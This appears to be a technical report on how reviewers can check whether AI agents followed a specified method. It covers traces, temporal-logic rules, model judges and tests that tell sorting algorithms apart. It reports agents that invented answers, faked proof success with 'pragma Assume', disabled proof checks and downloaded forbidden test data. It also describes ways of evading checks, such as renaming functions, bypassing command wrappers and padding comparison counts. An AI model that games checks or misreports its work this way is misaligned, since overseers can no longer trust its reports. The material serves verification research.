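An agent's answer can still help establish what happened if it contains details that can be checked. When the user asked the agent that invented the interview answers where they came from, it wrote that it had been "effectively making up all the decisions myself". The 16 empty tool outputs confirm this. The admission was useful because it pointed to those outputs, which would be just as convincing without it.

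Much about the dispute remains unverified. Keeper chose and redacted the exhibits, and Neon summarised the timeline. Kozloski was still collecting the logs that he said would support his claim about the IQ model. The pixel artist Astropulse posted images from two models he was training, one built with Claude and a much better one built with Neon, but Arbus objected that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". The cause could also be more mundane. When users complained in 2025 that Claude lied about its code changes, some suspected deliberate throttling, but Anthropic blamed unrelated bugs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code* (2025).

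Checking whether the agents followed the lead's instruction doesn't require knowing their motive. The code shows whether the program dropped any preferences, and measuring accuracy with and without them would show whether the lead's exception applied.

### Reports that a reader can check

An agent can use its report to guide a reviewer to the evidence. It has just worked through the files, so it can point to the 20 lines that matter in a repository of 20,000. It can also disclose that it departed from the specified method. An unprompted admission such as "I used the library sort because my version was too slow" is more credible than a claim of success, because agents tend to oversell their work. An admission loses that added credibility if it comes after the user has accused the agent, because it is then the answer the user seems to want.

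An agent's claims are most useful when a check can refute them. In Transluce's example of accurate reporting, the agent wrote, "All 256 tests pass, 8 integration tests deselected as expected," and the tool output listed 256 passed and 8 deselected. A different number in the output would have shown the claim to be false, whereas "everything works" has no such obvious test.

The same principle can apply to a specified method. Suppose that the agent delivers this file, `sort.py`, shown with line numbers:

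```text
 1  def merge_sort(items):
 2      src = list(items)
 3      n = len(src)
 4      width = 1
 5      while width < n:
 6          out = []
 7          for lo in range(0, n, 2 * width):
 8              mid = min(lo + width, n)
 9              hi = min(lo + 2 * width, n)
10              i, j = lo, mid
11              while i < mid and j < hi:
12                  if src[j] < src[i]:
13                      out.append(src[j])
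14                      j += 1
15                  else:
16                      out.append(src[i])
17                      i += 1
18              out.extend(src[i:mid] + src[j:hi])
19          src = out
20          width *= 2
21      return src
```

The user takes the left column of the report from the written specification, and the agent fills in the rest:

| Requirement | Agent's claim | Evidence |
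|---|---|---|
| Blocks start at one item and double after each pass | `width` starts at 1 and doubles | Lines 4 and 20 |
| Neighbouring blocks merge from left to right, and the left item goes first if two are equal | The program takes the right item only if it is strictly smaller | Lines 7–18, especially line 12 |
| No library routine sorts or merges | The only calls are to `list`, `len`, `range`, `min`, `append` and `extend` | Lines 2, 3, 7–9, 13, 16 and 18 |
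| The function returns the list from the last pass | Each pass replaces `src`, and the function returns `src` | Lines 19 and 21 |
| The first pass sorts each pair | 5, 2, 7, 4, 3, 1, 8, 6 becomes 2, 5, 4, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8 | `python show_passes.py`, with its output attached |
| At most n log₂ n comparisons, with the logarithm rounded up | Not checked | None |
| Departures from the specification | None | Rows above |

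Because the user chose the rows, the agent cannot omit the algorithm as a minor detail. If it had called the built-in sort, it would have to say so, leave a cell empty or cite a merge loop that isn't there. For the trace theorem, one row would be for the line where the Lean proof applies the diagonalisation theorem, and the chatbot's proof has no such line.

The report should also identify the exact version of the file, because line numbers change as the file is edited. A reviewer also has to open `show_passes.py` to check that it prints the passes of the algorithm in `sort.py` and not those of a separate copy. An agent can invent an attached output as easily as an interview answer, so the reviewer should rerun the command or find the original output in the trace.

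## Inspecting the trace of the agent's work

A reviewer who doubts an agent's claim that the tests passed can look for the test command and its output in the trace. The trace matters even more when the specified method is a procedure for the agent to carry out.

### What a trace contains and who records it

The simplest useful trace is a list of tool calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each call's tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) explains why such a list is often not enough. The list can show that a customer-service agent issued a $50 refund, but not whether the company's policy allowed it or what the agent told the customer. Checking those also requires the messages and the written policy. For a coding task, the equivalents are the user's request, the repository's instruction files and a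 copy of the changed files after each step.

A trace counts as evidence only if something other than the agent records it. A log that the agent keeps in a notes file is another self-report. In the benchmark *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the software that carries out the tool calls also adds every message, call and result to an append-only record. A coding agent with command-line access may be able to edit any file on its machine, so the recording program should store the trace where the agent has no write permission.

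Even an unaltered log can have gaps. The command `python run.py` appears as a single line in the trace, however many files the script opens or pages it downloads. A log that saves only the model's current prompt also lacks the helper agents' steps and the details of anything the program has since summarised. A team can close most of these gaps by saving each step as it happens, keeping the helper agents' traces and recording network traffic outside the agent's machine.

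| Question | Evidence in the trace | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the paper? | A call that opened the file, with the relevant pages in its output | Whether the agent used what it read |
| Did it run the required command? | The command and its output | Whether the files changed afterwards |
| Did it work in the required order? | The positions of the calls | The order of steps inside a script |
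| Did it use a forbidden source? | File names, searches and web addresses in the calls | Downloads inside a script, and text the model remembers from training |

Agents can answer from memory instead of reading the files more often than a user might expect. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where to find particular functions and classes in 16 public Python repositories, and gave them tools for listing and reading files. With an ordinary prompt, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly about half the time, but each of their correct answers included at least one name, path or number that hadn't appeared in any tool output. This is a strict test, since a single unseen detail fails an answer. But accuracy across the three models also fell from 52% on popular repositories to 24% on obscure ones, as it would if the models were relying on memory, though popular repositories may also differ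 in size and complexity. If the user wanted answers based on the current files, correct answers from memory are false passes.

### Rules about order in time

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for statements about the order of events, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. Each makes a claim about the current line of a trace and the lines after it:

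- G p ("globally"): p is true at this line and at every later one.
- F p ("finally"): p is true at this line or at some later one.
- X p ("next"): p is true at the next line.
- p W q ("weak until"): p stays true until a line where q is true. If q is never true, p stays true to the end.

Suppose a person describes bottom-up merge sort in a file called `spec.md`. The same folder contains a colleague's finished version, in `reference/`, which the person wants to compare with the agent's work later. The agent must read the specification before it edits `sort.py`, test the program after its last edit, and leave the colleague's version unopened. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the three rules are:

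1. ¬edit W spec
2. G (edit → F test)
3. G ¬reference

Here "edit" is true at any line that changes `sort.py`, "spec" at any line that reads `spec.md`, "test" at any line that runs the test suite, and "reference" at any line that opens a file in `reference/`. The agent leaves this trace:

```text
 1  list files           sort.py, spec.md, show_passes.py, tests/, reference/
 2  read spec.md         full text of the specification
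 3  edit sort.py         first version
 4  run pytest           11 passed, 1 failed (empty list)
 5  read sort.py         current version
 6  edit sort.py         handle the empty list
 7  run pytest           12 passed
 8  run show_passes.py   prints the list after each pass
 9  edit sort.py         simplify the merge loop
10  closing message      "Bottom-up merge sort done. All 12 tests pass."
```

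The agent satisfies rule 1, because it reads the specification at line 2 before making its first edit at line 3. It also satisfies rule 3, because it lists the forbidden folder's name at line 1 but opens nothing in it. Rule 2 requires a later test for each edit. The tests at lines 4 and 7 follow the edits at lines 3 and 6, but no test follows the edit at line 9, so the agent has broken the rule. Its closing message is true of the version it tested at line 7, but is unsupported for the delivered version because that includes the untested edit, which may well be harmless.

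Small changes to a formula can change which traces pass. F allows the test to come at any later line, so one test after the last edit would satisfy rule 2 for all three edits. The stricter rule G (edit → X test) requires a test on the line right after each edit, so it would reject an agent that rereads its code before testing it.

A program can stop violations of some rules before they happen. If the agent asks to open a file in `reference/`, the program can refuse, because nothing the agent does later could undo the breach. The program can't judge Rule 2 until the trace ends, because the agent might still run the tests after line 9. Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if an unfinished trace can show that the agent has broken it, and they check the other rules after the run is over.

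An agent could obey all three rules and still deliver a file that calls Python's built-in sort. A reviewer can read the code in the trace's edits, but the rules cover only what the agent did. Checking what `sort.py` does when it runs requires tests on the delivered program.

### Scoring and blocking with AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez used rules of this kind to test seven models on 12 types of procedure with loops, branches and lists. In one, the model fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results. The tools have uninformative names such as `tool_a` and do simple arithmetic, so the correct answer depends on using them. For each task, a program carried out the procedure and generated six types of rule from its own trace:

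| Type of rule | What it requires | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent calls the right tool and not the one for the other branch | 2 |
| Given arguments | The agent uses the values stated in the request | 1.5 |
| Overall sequence | The calls follow the order of the whole procedure | 4 |
| Local order | One particular call comes before another | 3 |
| Number of calls | The agent calls a tool exactly as often as required | 3 |
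| Exact arguments | All values are right, including those computed from earlier results | 1 |

The compliance score is the total weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight of all the rules. In one example the weights total 46.5, so an agent that breaks one rule of weight 4 scores 1 − 4/46.5, or about 0.91. The score is useful for comparing models, but someone who has banned a source wants to know whether the agent broke that rule, and an average can hide this.

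Compliance and correctness often diverged, as these three models show:

| Model | Compliance score | Overall-sequence rules satisfied | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 15.3% | 94.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always gave the right answer but seldom followed the whole prescribed sequence. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure more closely but gave the wrong answer more than half the time, so an outcome check and a compliance score can't replace each other. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often sent several calls at once where the procedure required one at a time. This doesn't change the answer when no call depends on another's result. Whether it then counts as a method substitution depends on why the person asked for that order.

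The software can also enforce the same rules during a run. In the block-and-warn setting, it blocks a call that breaks an enforceable rule and sends the agent a warning. If the agent immediately repeats the identical call, the software treats this as a deliberate override and allows the call. The soft-block setting has no override and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Block-and-warn raised the compliance of five of the seven models, in one case from 0.596 to 0.867, and slightly lowered that of the two Qwen models. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Soft-block gave Qwen3.5-397B its best score, but for three of the seven models it was worse than both block-and-warn and no intervention, because a run that ends early leaves the remaining steps undone. In real work, ending early can also leave a transaction half finished. Block-and-warn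 is unsuitable for an absolute ban, such as the one on the colleague's solution, because agents can override it, although they rarely did.

### Turning written instructions into checks

Few developers know the temporal logic needed to write such rules, but many already keep instructions for agents in a file such as AGENTS.md, with lines like "Use pnpm, not npm" (both install JavaScript packages). *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns these lines into programs that check the agent's work.

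An instruction's meaning can depend on the headings above it, so the system first uses a language model to rewrite each instruction with that context. For example, "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes "For backend testing, use the pytest framework". The model then assigns each instruction to one of four groups, and a coding agent writes the check. The developer can read and edit the checks before using them.

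- For instructions about commands, ContextCov puts a small program named `npm`, for example, where the command line will find it before the real one. It runs the checks and then either refuses the command or passes it on.
- For instructions about code, it parses each file into a syntax tree and searches the tree for forbidden patterns.
- For instructions about structure, it builds a map of which files import which others.
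- For instructions that require judgment, a model judge reads the change, and can only warn.

A ban on library sorts would belong to the second group, implemented as a search for calls to `sorted` and similar functions. As described earlier, a program can evade such a search by giving the function another name. An agent can also bypass the checks on commands by typing the full path of the real `npm` instead of running the substitute. Sharma designed the system for well-intentioned agents that make mistakes.

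To measure ContextCov's accuracy, Sharma had a language model write instruction files for 12 well-known Python projects, using their documentation and settings. ContextCov generated 788 checks from these files, and the checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code. Human annotators examined a random sample of 384 and confirmed 82.8%, so roughly one in six was a false alarm. A likely cause is that ContextCov interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, given "Use pnpm", it blocks three rival programs everywhere, even if the developer meant only one folder. The annotators saw only code that a check had flagged, so we can't tell from the study how many violations the checks missed.

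Sharma then gave an agent 300 bug-fixing tasks. With ContextCov's feedback, 88.3% of the final changes were free of violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the instruction file and 50.3% when a second model criticised its work in prose. These figures overstate the benefit of ContextCov because the agent had up to five rounds to satisfy the same checks that graded it. Satisfying a check that misrepresented its instruction would also have raised the score. The projects' own tests are better evidence. With ContextCov, 57.3% of the bug fixes passed those tests, compared with 53.0% without it, so the checks at least did not stop the agent from fixing bugs.

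### What outcome checks accept

The largest counts of false passes come from customer service, where the procedure is usually written down. In the benchmark τ-bench, agents deal with simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, and are scored mainly on whether the database ends in the right state. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read the full transcripts of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes and look for six kinds of fault: breaking the company's policy, misstating the policy, claiming actions the agent had not taken, misreporting data, ignoring the customer's wishes, and leaving a question unanswered.

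About 27% of GPT-5's successes contained at least one such fault, as did 78% of Mistral-Large-3's on the airline tasks. Counting only faultless successes also changed the ranking of the models. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%) but had fewer faultless successes (16% against 27%). Most of the six faults concern what the agent told the customer, so these figures overstate how often an agent reached the right result by the wrong steps.

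CXBench is closer to the subject because its "false-pass" is also a run with an acceptable outcome and a faulty process. Its 120 tasks come from six regulated fields, including banking and healthcare. For example, if a customer reports a banking error by telephone and the bank wants written confirmation, United States rules require the bank to say so and give an address. The bank's record of the dispute is the same whether or not the agent does this. For each such requirement, Yu, Zhang and colleagues specify what evidence the trace must contain. Fixed rules check matters such as order, and a model judge checks whether the agent's words met the requirement.

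The outcome check accepted 582 of 840 attempts by seven models, but 466 of those 582 (80%) were false passes. The 80% figure does not transfer to other work, because a single missing notice is enough to fail a run and the seven models did not include the strongest ones available. The figure also relies heavily on the model judge, since 329 of the 466 runs were rejected by the model judge alone.

### How often a model judge is wrong

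A model judge can miss a violation or reject a sound run, and *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that reporting only one of these kinds of error is misleading. It uses a script that handles refund requests without error and a second program that inserts exactly one fault into a correct run. This produced 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with each faulty run paired with a clean counterpart. One fault is to issue the right refund without first checking that the customer is eligible, which leaves the agent's final reply unchanged.

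The same mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, then judged the runs in two ways. As a reply-only judge, it saw only the customer's request and the final reply. As a step judge, it saw everything and was instructed to check each step. Among the 200 faults that did not change the reply, the reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76%, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean twins just as often, because the text it saw was the same, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. The step judge flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

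Judges that could see the agent's steps still made many errors. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, saw every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all the clean ones. The step judge caught only 9 of the 50 cases in which the agent added an invented promise to its reply. Results also depended on the judge's instructions. When Mohammadi showed the larger model every step but asked only about the reply, it flagged 6 of the 50 runs that used a wrong tool.

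Inserted faults are tidier than real ones, so Mohammadi also had a model handle 60 requests and compared new verdicts with those of a rule-based checker. The last row of this table gives the corresponding figures for CXBench's judge, which a human expert checked on 120 traces.

| Judge | Runs | Violations missed | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi, reply only | Inserted faults | 116 of 300 | 33 of 100 |
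| Mohammadi, every step | Inserted faults | 43 of 300 | 0 of 100 |
| Mohammadi, reply only | A model's own runs | 2 of 13 | 18 of 47 |
| Mohammadi, every step | A model's own runs | 7 of 13 | 4 of 47 |
| CXBench | A model's own runs | 10 of 93 | 4 of 27 |

The step judge missed seven of the 13 real violations, though 13 is a small sample. In all seven, the agent had looked up the order and then stopped, with a reply that sounded like a solution. The CXBench judge did better, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues had used the same 120 traces to improve it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Its passing verdicts are also less reliable than its failing ones, since the expert would have failed 10 of the 33 runs it passed. For τ-bench, Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that their judge had rejected and found that 5–6% were false alarms. They reviewed only rejected runs, so they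 could not find violations the judge had missed.

Fixed rules can also fail on real runs. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required the agent to call its tools in a set order. It caught all 50 inserted wrong-tool faults and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that his checker had passed, because real agents don't always work in the same order as the scripted one. It is therefore worth testing an order rule on several runs known to be acceptable before using it to reject anything.

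### Auditing a trace too long to read

The trace on the sorting task has ten lines, but a research project that runs for weeks can produce millions of lines of logs and code. Nobody will read all of that, but another agent may be able to find the relevant part. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a research system that saves every query, its result and a copy of the code at that point.

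One test used 50 claims from the system's final report on a project to classify variable stars, 25 of them altered to make the results look better. An audit agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the altered claims by checking the claims against the trace. Across five different selections of altered claims, its average F1 score, which combines missed alterations and false alarms, was 0.965, where 1 is perfect. That score allows fewer than two mistakes among the 50 claims, so neither error rate can be much above 7%.

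Without the trace, the audit agent's score fell to 0.268, which means it found at most about eight of the 25 altered claims. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667. The drop is good evidence that the audit agent used the trace and did not just pick out claims that sounded too good. The task was favourable to it, though, because the true value of each altered claim was somewhere in the record. A silent method substitution may leave no such contradiction between claim and record. If the coding agent never wrote down which algorithm it used, the auditor has to recognise the algorithm from the code.

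The way a trace is organised also affected what auditors found. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on the records of two other research agents, and scores were lower. One altered claim gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted pointed to another file instead of giving the number. In another case, the altered report omitted the warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate a model. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered over several experiments.

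An audit agent can also help a person find errors. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors that researchers had inserted into a paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each, while the four who could also question an audit agent about the trace found an average of 3.5. The difference is large, but groups of four are too small for a precise estimate. Of the 33 problems the second group reported, 14 matched an inserted error. The other 19 may include real errors that nobody inserted, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

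During that exercise, an audit agent also found that the research system had downloaded the test data for a protein task, which its instructions prohibited. The auditor noticed that the system was using stored predictions, traced them to the download, and identified the round in which it had happened. Queen and colleagues restored the state saved before that round, blocked the web addresses, and reran the rest. The final report and the finished model would probably not have revealed the download.

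### Taking the choice away from the agent

Sometimes the person can arrange the work so that the agent cannot depart from the method. Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (2026) describes a team studying how the number of search results affects the quality of an agent's answers. The experiment depended on the agent requesting a fixed number each time. The prompt told GPT-4o-mini that it must request nine, but it did so in only 68.4% of 1,135 calls. The team noticed because it recorded the number in every call.

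The team then removed the number from the prompt and told the agent to send the code word "dinosaur" instead. The search service looked up the code word and applied the corresponding settings, including the nine results. The agent sent the right code word in all 1,135 calls of the new test. Microsoft suggests that models adjust a setting when they understand what it does, and leave a meaningless word alone. This is plausible, but the team never tested it by trying a code word with an obvious meaning.

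An agent could still send the wrong code, so this arrangement simplifies the check but doesn't remove the need for it. Microsoft considers it cleaner to hide the setting from the agent altogether. If the service always returns nine results, that setting doesn't need to be checked in the trace. CXBench applies the same idea to a sequence of steps. The agent can only prepare a form, and the software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, the share of tasks on which it passed both the outcome and the process checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Leaving out the checks on submission brought the share back to 18.3%, so nearly all of the drop came from the submission step.

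This works for any part of a method that the person can fix in advance. A researcher who wants a replication can supply a script that already sets the statistical test and the rules for excluding participants, and let the agent prepare only the data. It does not help when the agent has to write the method itself, as when someone requests a bottom-up merge sort because they have no trusted version to supply.

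## Testing a program for the specified algorithm

When the agent has to write the algorithm itself, as in the sorting task, the reviewer has to examine the delivered program, and ordinary tests of its output are not enough. The reviewer also needs a discriminating test, one on which the specified method and its likely substitutes behave measurably differently. Such a test runs the program on an input that exposes the difference, and usually measures something other than the output.

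### Searching for required and forbidden parts

The easiest check is to search the code for what the specification requires or forbids. A call graph, which maps the functions that each function calls, extends the search beyond one file. For the `sort.py` that the agent delivered earlier, the graph is small and matches the list of calls in the agent's report. Under the restricted rules for sorting functions, the graph rules out a library sort, but it doesn't show that the function merges anything. If the merging were in a separate function, the graph could show that `merge_sort` calls it, but not that `merge_sort` uses the result.

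Recording calls while the program runs catches some function calls that a text search misses. Python's `sys.setprofile` reports each call that Python code makes to a built-in function, so it detects `sorted` even if the program calls it by another name. However, this method covers only the inputs the reviewer tries, and it misses a built-in that another built-in calls, as in `map(sorted, [items])`.

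A search also finds only the forbidden parts that somebody thought to list. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for machine-checked proof. In one program the agent could not prove some of the required properties, so it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a claim without proof, and reported success. Philipp banned this use of the command. The agent then used the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places to exclude code from proof. Some code, such as network connections, legitimately needs that setting, so a complete ban would have been wrong and a person had to review each use.

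### Counting comparisons

A tester can count a Python program's comparisons without editing the program, by giving it objects that log every comparison:

```python
class Item:
    log = []
    def __init__(self, value):
        self.value = value
    def __lt__(self, other):
        Item.log.append((self.value, other.value))
        return self.value < other.value
```

Python also uses this method for `a > b`, by swapping the two objects, and a program that tries `a <= b` stops with an error. The length of the log is therefore the number of comparisons. These are the counts for 1,024 distinct items:

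| Program | Sorted input | Reversed input |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up merge sort | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Bottom-up merge sort with a check before each merge | 1,023 | 6,143 |
| Timsort, Python's built-in sort | about 1,023 | about 1,023 |
| Insertion sort | 1,023 | 523,776 |

All of them can be derived by hand. When the input is sorted, every item in a left block is smaller than every item in the block to its right. Merging two blocks of b items uses up the left block after b comparisons, and the program then copies the right block without more comparisons. Lecture slides from Princeton give this as the best case for a merge. Each pass therefore makes 512 comparisons, and ten passes make 5,120. On reversed input, the right block runs out first, after the same number of comparisons.

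The program that checks before each merge makes 1,023 comparisons on sorted input, one per merge, because every check succeeds and no merging follows. On reversed input every check fails, so the program also makes all 5,120 ordinary comparisons, 6,143 in total.

Insertion sort compares each new item with the ones before it, from right to left, until it finds the item's place. For 1,024 items, this takes 1,023 comparisons if the list is already sorted and 1 + 2 + … + 1,023 = 523,776 if it is reversed. Timsort first looks for stretches that are already in order. Real Python's *Timsort* explains that these can be ascending or strictly descending, and that the program reverses a descending one in place. Either list is a single such stretch, which Timsort confirms in 1,023 comparisons. According to Python's notes on the algorithm, N − 1 is the fewest comparisons Timsort needs for N items.

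The sorted list is a poor test for the specification written earlier, which allows the check before each merge. Plain bottom-up merge sort makes 5,120 comparisons on it, and the other three programs all make 1,023. A tester who accepted only 5,120 would reject a permitted program, and one who accepted both counts would also pass Timsort and insertion sort. The reversed list gives a different count for each of the four programs, so the tester can accept 5,120 and 6,143 and reject the other two. It also distinguishes the hybrid that sorts blocks of four by insertion and then merges them, which makes 5,632 comparisons.

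Top-down merge sort also makes 5,120 comparisons on both lists, so neither list distinguishes it from bottom-up merge sort. Because 1,024 is a power of two, the two versions perform the same merges in a different order. A sorted list of 1,025 items does distinguish them. The bottom-up version leaves the last item over in every pass until the final one, where it compares that item with all 1,024 others, for a total of 6,144 comparisons. The top-down version splits the list almost evenly and makes 5,131 comparisons if it puts the longer half first, or 5,121 if it puts the shorter half first. The order of the items matters too, since on 1,025 reversed items the bottom-up version and the top-down version with the longer half first both make 5,121 comparisons.

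The log also shows which items were compared and in what order. This distinguishes bottom-up from top-down merge sort on 1,024 items, where both make the same total number of comparisons. The bottom-up version first compares neighbours in 512 separate pairs, starting with items 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. The top-down version also starts with those two pairs, but its third comparison is between an item from the first pair and one from the second. This check doesn't depend on how the agent named its variables.

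An agent that knows the expected totals can fake them. On both lists, Timsort makes 4,097 fewer comparisons than the expected 5,120, so a program could call `sorted`, make 4,097 pointless comparisons and return the library's result. It would pass both counting tests and every ordinary test of the output, and it would meet the specification's limit of 10,240 comparisons. A shuffled list would probably expose the program, because the correct count for such a list depends on the order of its items. The tester can find that count by running a simple bottom-up merge sort on the same list, and should shuffle the list only after the agent has delivered the program.

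Matching the full log is harder to fake, because the program has to make the same comparisons as a real merge sort in the same order. But the program could still run a merge sort just to produce the log and get its output another way.

### Measuring growth with input size

If the person named an algorithm for its speed, a natural check is to measure how the number of operations grows with input size. Doubling a reversed input from 1,024 to 2,048 items multiplies insertion sort's comparisons by 4 and bottom-up merge sort's by 2.2. Programs that try every possibility, like those that agents wrote for the assignment problem in Vero, would be noticeable at even smaller sizes.

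Running time is a weaker measure than a count. According to estimates in the Princeton slides, a computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second sorts a thousand items instantly with either insertion sort or merge sort, but a million items take one second with merge sort and 2.8 hours with insertion sort. Timing therefore can't distinguish the two algorithms if the tests sort only short lists, and the time for any list also depends on the machine and what else it is running.

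Measuring how running time grows cannot distinguish algorithms whose times grow at the same rate, such as top-down and bottom-up merge sort. Whether two algorithms' times grow at the same rate can also depend on the input. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) note that merge sorts starting from existing ordered stretches, called runs, can sort n items in time proportional to n + n log ρ, where ρ is the number of runs. A shuffled list has about n/2 runs, so their time grows as n log n, like that of a plain merge sort. A sorted list has one run, so their time grows in proportion to n, while a plain merge sort still needs n log n.

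Shuffled lists also make it hard to tell efficient sorts apart by their total number of comparisons. Bottom-up merge sort averages about 8,950 comparisons on 1,024 shuffled items, and no comparison sort can average less than about 8,770, because it has to distinguish all 1,024! possible orders. Two good merge sorts will therefore have similar totals, so a tester who uses a shuffled list should compare the full logs.

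### Recording intermediate states

The specification lists what the program's data must look like after each pass, and a debugger can record what the data actually looks like. For `sort.py`, the tester would save `src` each time the program reaches line 20. On the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, the saved lists should be 7, 8, 5, 6, 3, 4, 1, 2, then 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4, then the sorted list. A sorted input would be useless for this check because a correct pass and a pass that does nothing would both leave it unchanged.

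The tester has to know which variable holds the list, but the specification lets the agent choose variable names. One solution is for the request to require a record, for instance by having the function call a supplied `report(list)` after each pass. The call has to pass the same list that the next pass reads, because otherwise the agent could report lists that the program doesn't use.

For methods that consist of calls to other functions, the tester can replace each of those functions with a wrapper that records the call and passes it on. *SPECGUARDBENCH* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Two functions that draw a chart must confirm that the plotting software is installed before doing anything else. A faulty version makes the same calls in the reverse order and returns the same chart, so an output check accepts it,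 but wrappers reveal the wrong order.

### Disabling the required component

Ma and colleagues disabled the functions in an agent's library and found that the tests still passed, which showed that the library was unused. The same method can test part of a single function. Lines 11–17 of `sort.py`, the merge loop, choose the smaller of two items and add it to the output. If the tester deletes them, line 18 copies the two blocks unmerged, and the function returns the list in its original order. This shows that the merge loop does the sorting. If a program had discarded its merge sort's result and returned the list from a library sort, the output would have stayed sorted after the deletion.

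The test needs an unsorted list, because the damaged `sort.py` still returns the right answer for a sorted one. The tester also has to check how the program fails. If the deletion causes a syntax error or removes a variable that later lines use, the failure is not evidence of the component's role.

Deleting a component can show that a program needs it, but not how much of the sorting the component does. A program could sort each half of the list with the built-in function and then merge the halves with its own loop. Deleting that loop would break the program, even though the built-in function had done nearly all the sorting. A fallback can also hide a merge that the program normally uses. If the program calls `sorted` whenever the merged list is out of order, it would still return a correct list after the deletion, and the tester might conclude that it never used the merge. This specification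 forbids such a fallback. Counting comparisons before and after the deletion helps with both cases.

### Checking a planned mechanism by its use of resources

Some specified methods concern how a program uses the hardware. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing GPU kernels, the programs that carry out heavy calculations on graphics processors. One agent writes a plan that covers, for example, how to divide the work among threads, where to keep intermediate results and how much of the chip's fastest memory each thread may use. The plan serves as a specified method for a second agent, which implements it.

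Each milestone in the plan has conditions for correctness, speed and what Chen and colleagues call mechanism validation, which checks that the finished kernel has the execution or resource characteristics named in the plan. The test harness measures the kernel and compares the measurements with the plan, and the second agent can't proceed to the next milestone until the kernel passes. The harness also rejects any kernel that does the computation by calling the existing implementation it is meant to replace.

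Speed alone is a poor guide to whether an agent used the specified mechanism. In one case, each group of threads in the old kernel processed one block of data and then ended. The plan called for groups that stay active and process several blocks in turn. This change made the kernel only about 0.8% faster, although it allowed a later change that gained about 6.1%. Many small adjustments could produce a 0.8% gain, so it is weak evidence that the agent reorganised the threads. The number of thread groups the kernel starts would be much better evidence, because the planned design starts fewer groups than there are blocks.

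Resource measurements are still only indirect evidence of a kernel's design. Two designs can use the same amount of memory, and a kernel can reserve memory for a mechanism that contributes little. Chen and colleagues do not report how often their validation accepts a kernel that lacks the planned mechanism. They did, as a diagnostic, remove the step that writes one kernel's results. The kernel's performance changed by about 6.0%, which helped them find time it could use for other work.

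The system's output checks accepted at least one shortcut. When Chen and colleagues removed the plan template, the agents produced a kernel that ran 16.2% faster than the expert version and passed the error limits, but it calculated with lower internal precision. Numerical programs seldom match to the last digit, so their tests must allow small errors, and a program that uses a different method can still pass. Some of these kernels carry a running memory through a long sequence, and another possible shortcut is to mishandle how that memory fades. The harness catches this by testing sequences that depend on distant items.

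### What a proof of correctness leaves open

A proof covers every input, which no set of tests can do, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to implement 77 textbook algorithms and prove them correct in Lean, Dafny or Verus. A sorting specification requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. Bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy it, so a proof that a program meets it doesn't show which algorithm the program uses.

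The benchmark's linear search task has the same gap. Given a sorted list and a target, the program must return a position such that every earlier item is smaller than the target and no later item is. The published solution moves through the list one item at a time, but a binary search would also satisfy the specification.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a model judge, which reads the task description and each program that the verifier has accepted. Its prompt presents the program as a student's answer and warns that a student may have written a bubble sort where the description asked for quicksort. It rules out calls to a built-in version of the algorithm and tricks that bypass the verifier. The judge writes an analysis and then answers yes or no. These are the results for two of the models, out of 77 tasks in each language:

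| Model | Language | Accepted by the verifier | Also accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | Dafny | 43 | 31 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Verus | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Lean | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Dafny | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verus | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lean | 18 | 9 |

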